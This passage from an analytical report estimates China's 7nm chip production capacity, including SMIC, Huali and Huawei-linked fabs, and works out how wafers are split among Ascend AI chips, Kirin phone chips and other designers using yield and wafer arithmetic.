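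heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* suggests that Huali may use older ASML scanners. Multiple patterning requires each exposure to line up closely with the last, and ASML may not sell China its most accurate machines, so yields are likely to suffer. In August 2026, James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, still called SMIC China's only 7nm-class foundry. The following month, Hua Hong's listed company completed the share issue for its purchase of 97.5% of Huali, according to Chen (2026), in *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake*. The deal changes who owns the line but adds no wafers.

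A few thousand wafers per month would be a noticeable addition if SMIC has 20,000, but a small part of a national target of 100,000. Most of the rest would have to come from SMIC and the plants linked to Huawei, about which much less is known. KrASIA identifies two of the Huawei-linked companies as PengXinWei, a research base that runs pilot lines for Huawei, and Dongguan Guangmao, which was founded in late 2023 with support from Huawei and the city of Dongguan and aims to make chips more advanced than 10nm. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) describes an alleged network of at least 11 factories under Huawei's effective control, some of them for memory. Huawei denies this. None of these accounts gives a number of 7nm wafers.

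Spending on equipment suggests that the plants outside SMIC are substantial. *China Semicap* (Lin, Rasgon and colleagues, 2026), a report by the research firm Bernstein, estimates that chipmakers in China spent $10.6 billion on tools for advanced logic in 2024 and $19.2 billion in 2025, and will spend $24.3 billion in 2026. SMIC's capital spending in 2025, for all processes and including buildings, was $8.1 billion. Even if SMIC had spent all of that on tools for advanced logic, other buyers would have spent about $11 billion.

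Some of the difference may come from timing or from where Bernstein draws the line between advanced and mature logic. But the gap is so large that most of China's new advanced equipment in 2025 probably went to companies other than SMIC. These companies may be building their own lines or holding tools for later transfer to SMIC, as SiEn and Pensun did. The spending is therefore better evidence of a large national expansion than of high capacity at SMIC.

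### The supply of tools

Lin and colleagues report that imports of chipmaking equipment fell 13% in the first four months of 2026 compared with a year earlier, mainly because of declines in lithography and process control (inspection and measurement) tools. CSIS's sources blamed SMIC's poor yields on a shortage of inspection and measuring tools, and Chinese toolmakers remain furthest behind in lithography. ASML expected China to account for about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from 33% in 2025 and 41% in 2024, although part of that decline reflects growth in other countries.

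SMIC's 7nm expansion could have continued despite the fall in imports. The figures also cover equipment for memory and older processes, and chipmakers can install machines they bought earlier. Bernstein's analysts think imports include some stockpiling, and they still expected the 2026 total to reach about $43 billion, up from $39.2 billion in 2025. They also forecast that Chinese toolmakers' sales would grow 36%, to $15 billion. TechInsights' *Equipment Import Growth Slows but Concentrates in Major Fab Locations* (2026) finds imports increasingly concentrated in Shanghai, Guangdong and Beijing. SMIC has its advanced factories in Shanghai and is extending the technology to Beijing, and Dongguan Guangmao is in Guangdong, so the machines are at least arriving where 7nm lines would need them.

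## How the wafers are shared among Ascend, Kirin and other chips

Huawei needs SMIC's 7nm-class wafers for both its Ascend AI chips and its Kirin phone chips, and a growing number of other Chinese chip designers want them too. Capacity estimates have to account for this split because outsiders mostly count Ascend chips, which may take anywhere from a tenth to nearly half of the wafers.

### Who comes first

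Huawei's influence over SMIC comes from its size as a customer and its standing with the Chinese government, according to CSIS's sources. Two people told Nikkei that central and local authorities help decide how much capacity each chip designer receives. KrASIA's republished article puts Huawei first, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Sugon, and others such as Moore Threads and MetaX. In November 2025, sources told the Wall Street Journal (in the text carried by Magzter) that shortages had become so acute that the government had begun to intervene in how SMIC distributed its output and was trying to put Huawei's needs first.

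Huawei relied on one facility for both Ascend and Kirin chips, according to three people cited in the Reuters report *AI chip demand forces Huawei to slow smartphone production* (Potkin and Zhu, 2024). Low yield was limiting output, so Huawei gave Ascend priority and slowed production of its Mate 60 phones. It hoped the arrangement would be short-lived.

Ascend customers still had to wait. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, ordered more than 100,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024 but had received fewer than 30,000 by July, according to a Reuters story in the Taipei Times (2024).

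The number of companies seeking this capacity has since grown. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) lists six designers besides Huawei that rely on N+2 for their high-end chips: Cambricon, Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX, T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin. By July 2026, Liang and Li counted 15 chipmakers seeking SMIC's 7nm capacity.

### Die size and yield

Ascend dies are several times larger than Kirin dies, so a smaller share of them work. CSIS estimated that a wafer holds about 80 Ascend 910B dies, at 665.61 mm² each. A source told CSIS that about 16 of them, or 20%, were fully functional. Some of the others worked with reduced performance, but Huawei's customers had little interest in those.

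The standard yield model, Y = e^(−A × D), converts this into a defect density:

D = −ln(0.20) ÷ 6.66 cm² ≈ 0.24 fatal flaws per cm²

In February 2025, the Financial Times reported a yield of about 40% for SMIC's AI chips. That implies a defect density of about 0.14, the same value that SemiAnalysis used in 2023. CSIS's industry sources said the true figure was still 20%. CSIS suggested that the newspaper's sources might have counted dies with reduced performance.

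The table shows what each defect density would mean for three sizes of die.

| Defect density, per cm² | Ascend 910B, 666 mm² | Ascend 950, about 400 mm² | Kirin 9030, about 140 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 20% | 38% | 71% |
| 0.14 | 39% | 57% | 82% |

CSIS put the yield of SMIC's phone chips at 50% to 70%, which fits the higher defect density better, but only loosely. A 50% yield on a 140 mm² die would imply a defect density of 0.5 and an Ascend yield of only 4%. Phone chips may also fail for reasons other than random defects, such as using too much power. Defects also tend to cluster on wafers, so more large dies work than the formula predicts.

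CSIS's 20% yield estimate is for early 2025, and CSIS expected yield to improve as SMIC gained tools and experience. Morgan Stanley forecast yields of 30% for 2025 and 70% by 2027, according to Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. The 2027 figure looks optimistic. CSIS puts Nvidia's defect-free yield at roughly 41.5% when Nvidia moved to TSMC's 7nm process in 2020, and doubts that SMIC will match TSMC's best results.

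### From wafers to Ascends and back

An Ascend 910C contains two 910B dies. CSIS calculated what SMIC could make if it reached its target of 50,000 wafers per month and used all of them for this chip:

50,000 × 80 × 20% ÷ 2 = 400,000 Ascend 910Cs per month

Huawei would lose some of these when it joined the dies to their memory. CSIS's sources said about 75% of 910Cs survived this packaging step, which would leave 300,000 a month, or 3.6 million a year. CSIS thought SMIC was unlikely to give Ascend all its 7nm capacity.

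The same arithmetic works in reverse. Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, from September 2025, gives Huawei's plan for 2026 as up to 1.6 million dies. This matches the planned products: 600,000 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 of a new chip with four. At a 20% yield, SMIC would need

1,600,000 ÷ (80 × 20% × 12) ≈ 8,300 wafers per month,

or about 4,200 at 40%. The 1.6 million includes dies that Huawei already had in stock, so SMIC might need to make fewer. If the number leaves out packaging losses, SMIC would need to make about a third more.

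Ascend's share of capacity depends on yield and total capacity, both of which are disputed. The 2026 plan would take 42% of capacity if yield is 20% and capacity is 20,000 wafers per month, but only 9% if yield is 40% and capacity is 45,000.

### Estimates of Ascend's share

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues thought that SMIC was using a relatively low percentage of its capacity for Ascend, because small phone chips made better business sense while yields were poor. They also described a scenario in which Ascend would need at most 20,000 wafers per month to produce "millions of Ascend die per month". That must be a slip, because 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million such dies even if every one works. At 20,000 wafers per month, SMIC would produce 3.8 million good dies per year at a 20% yield and 7.7 million at 40%. That allocation would not be a small share either, since it is 44% of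 the 45,000 wafers per month that they estimated for the end of 2025.

Morgan Stanley's figure of 7,000 wafers per month for 2025 covers only SMIC's AI chips, mainly Ascend, so it is not directly comparable with estimates of total 7nm capacity. At the bank's 78 dies per wafer and 30% yield, that would supply about 2 million good dies a year. According to Zafar, Morgan Stanley expected at most 18,000 wafers per month by 2027.

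Patel and colleagues reached a similar number. They expected SMIC's 2025 production to be enough for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million single-die 910Bs, or about 2.5 million dies. SMIC could make that many from 7,000 wafers per month at a 38% yield, so the two firms may differ little on how many wafers Ascend used in 2025.

The Morgan Stanley numbers may be unreliable, because they reached the press through a snippet on social media. Zafar also gives the bank's forecast of SMIC's AI-chip revenue for 2025 as RMB58.5 million. For 84,000 wafers, that would be about RMB700 (roughly $100) per wafer, which is far too low, so someone probably wrote millions instead of billions.

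Bernstein models AI chip supply in dollars rather than wafers. Its *中国AI芯片大报告* (2025) projects that Chinese suppliers' share of the domestic AI chip market will rise from 17% in 2023 to 55% in 2027, partly because 7nm capacity is expanding rapidly. Bernstein thought foundry capacity and advanced packaging were probably the main bottlenecks for 2025.

Bernstein's forecast implies about $16 billion of sales by Chinese suppliers in 2025, which would buy roughly a million 910Cs at Morgan Stanley's price of RMB110,000 (about $15,000) each. At a 30% yield, their dies would need about 7,500 wafers per month. This is close to Morgan Stanley's estimate of 7,000, but partly by coincidence, since some of the sales were of chips from companies other than Huawei, and many Ascends contained dies that SMIC had not made.

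### What the 2025 counts leave out

Estimates of Huawei's Ascend production in 2025 differ by a factor of four. In June, Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the US Commerce Department, told Congress that production capacity for the year would be "at or below 200,000" chips (quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*). Patel and colleagues called a count of 200,000 "significantly off the mark" and estimated shipments of 805,000, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Epoch AI estimates production of 800,000.

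In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire treats 400,000 as the high end of public estimates for 2025. He attributes a count of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips to SemiAnalysis, but SemiAnalysis published 805,000 for 2025, and the count he gives is much closer to its forecast for 2026.

The table converts the various figures into wafers, assuming 80 dies per wafer, no packaging losses and no dies from anywhere but SMIC.

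| Estimate | Dies per year | Wafers per month at 20% yield | Wafers per month at 40% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler, 2025, if all were 910Cs | 400,000 | 2,100 | 1,000 |
| Bloomberg, 2025 | Up to 1 million | 5,200 | 2,600 |
| Patel and colleagues, 2025 shipments | 1.46 million | 7,600 | 3,800 |
| Patel and colleagues, SMIC's 2025 production | 2.5 million | 13,000 | 6,500 |
| Bloomberg, 2026 plan | 1.6 million | 8,300 | 4,200 |

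The assumption that SMIC made every die is wrong. Huawei used shell companies to order Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of US export controls. CSIS's government sources said Huawei obtained more than 2 million of these dies, while Patel and colleagues put the number above 2.9 million. According to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025), TechInsights found that TSMC made the logic dies in the 910C, and Samsung and SK Hynix made other critical components.

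The dies TSMC supplied could account for nearly every Ascend sold in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs. Together with the 805,000 in 2025, these would contain 2.0 to 2.2 million dies. If a quarter of the dies were lost in packaging, Huawei would have needed 2.6 to 3.0 million, about as many as TSMC supplied. McGuire raises the possibility that SMIC made few or none of the dies in 910Bs and 910Cs.

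Patel and colleagues think that SMIC made many Ascend chips but that some stayed unfinished because Huawei lacked memory for them. They estimated that China had acquired 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, and expected the foreign supply to run out by the end of 2025.

The count of about 800,000 Ascends is therefore consistent with both almost no Ascend wafers at SMIC in 2025 and the 13,000 per month in the table. It is even weaker evidence of SMIC's total 7nm capacity, which also serves phones and other customers. Kessler's lower count has the same weakness. He may have meant only chips with SMIC-made dies, which would explain part of the gap, but he does not say so in his quoted remarks.

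### Kirin and the other customers

Kirin may use more wafers than Ascend. About 450 dies the size of the Kirin 9030 fit on a wafer, so at the 50% to 70% yields CSIS gives for phone chips, each wafer provides 225 to 315 working dies. Every 10 million phones a year would then require 2,600 to 3,700 wafers per month.

The calculation still needs the number of phones. If Huawei used 40 million such chips a year, an illustrative figure, Kirin would take 10,600 to 14,800 wafers per month. Adding Morgan Stanley's 7,000 for AI chips would bring the total to between 17,600 and 21,800. With 20 million chips, the total would be 12,300 to 14,400. Uncertainty about the number of phones could therefore change the total by roughly as much as Morgan Stanley's entire AI estimate.

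Lin, Ma and Cui (2026), in *China Semis*, expect Huawei's next Kirin phone chip to stack two dies, for example an N+3 die on top of an N+2 die. If each were as large as the Kirin 9030, the wafers needed per phone would at least double.

Huawei could also free wafers for AI by making fewer phone chips. Patel and colleagues see no strategic reason for SMIC to make them, since other Chinese phone companies can still buy chips from TSMC. They also believe Huawei has obtained server processors and networking chips from TSMC through shell companies, which would leave more of SMIC's capacity for Ascend. If that supply ended, those products would compete with Ascend and Kirin for SMIC's wafers.

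Among the other customers, Cambricon has the clearest published target. According to Bloomberg sources cited by TrendForce, it aimed to ship about 500,000 AI chips in 2026, more than triple its 2025 output. If each chip had one die the size of a 910B's, Cambricon would need about 2,600 wafers per month at a 20% yield, or 1,300 at 40%. TrendForce doubted that SMIC could spare enough capacity for such an increase.

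### Smaller dies in 2026

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Ascend production to fall to about 300,000 in 2026 because Huawei would run out of foreign memory. Epoch AI instead estimates that it will rise to 1.5 million. The two agree fairly closely on how many chips Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory will support. Patel and colleagues expected enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and Epoch AI expects enough for about 240,000 of the newer Ascend 950DT.

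Most of the difference comes from chips that aren't limited by the memory shortage. Epoch AI's total includes 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which probably use slower but more plentiful memory. It also includes 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled memory, and 80,000 950DTs with smuggled memory.

The Ascend 950 has two logic dies of about 400 mm², compared with two of about 665 mm² in the 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies to improve yield as it came to depend more on SMIC. About 143 of the smaller dies fit on a wafer. At 0.24 defects per cm², 54 would work, more than three times the 16 good dies from a wafer of 910Bs.

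The real gain is probably smaller, because the Ascend 950 uses the newer and more complicated N+3 process. In December 2025, TrendForce estimated N+3 yields at around 20%, but did not specify the die size. If the Ascend 950 had that yield, each wafer would still provide about 29 good dies, nearly twice as many as a wafer of 910Bs.

Making the chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would then take about 10,700 wafers per month at a 20% yield, with 6,200 for the 950s and 4,500 for the 910Cs. At yields of 38% for the 950s and 40% for the 910Cs, it would take about 5,500. Packaging losses of 25% would raise this range to 7,400–14,300, while any remaining TSMC dies would lower it.

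US officials considered a much higher forecast when they decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. They expected capacity for the 910C to reach "a few million" in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in the House Select Committee's letter. Even 2 million 910Cs would take 20,800 wafers per month at a 20% yield, or 10,400 at 40%, not counting packaging losses. The committee's chairman doubted that China could make the 910C at scale.

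The smaller dies also allow Ascend production to grow faster than wafer capacity. If yields stayed at 20% and SMIC made all the dies, Huawei could increase production by 86%, from 805,000 Ascends in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026, with only about 41% more wafers.
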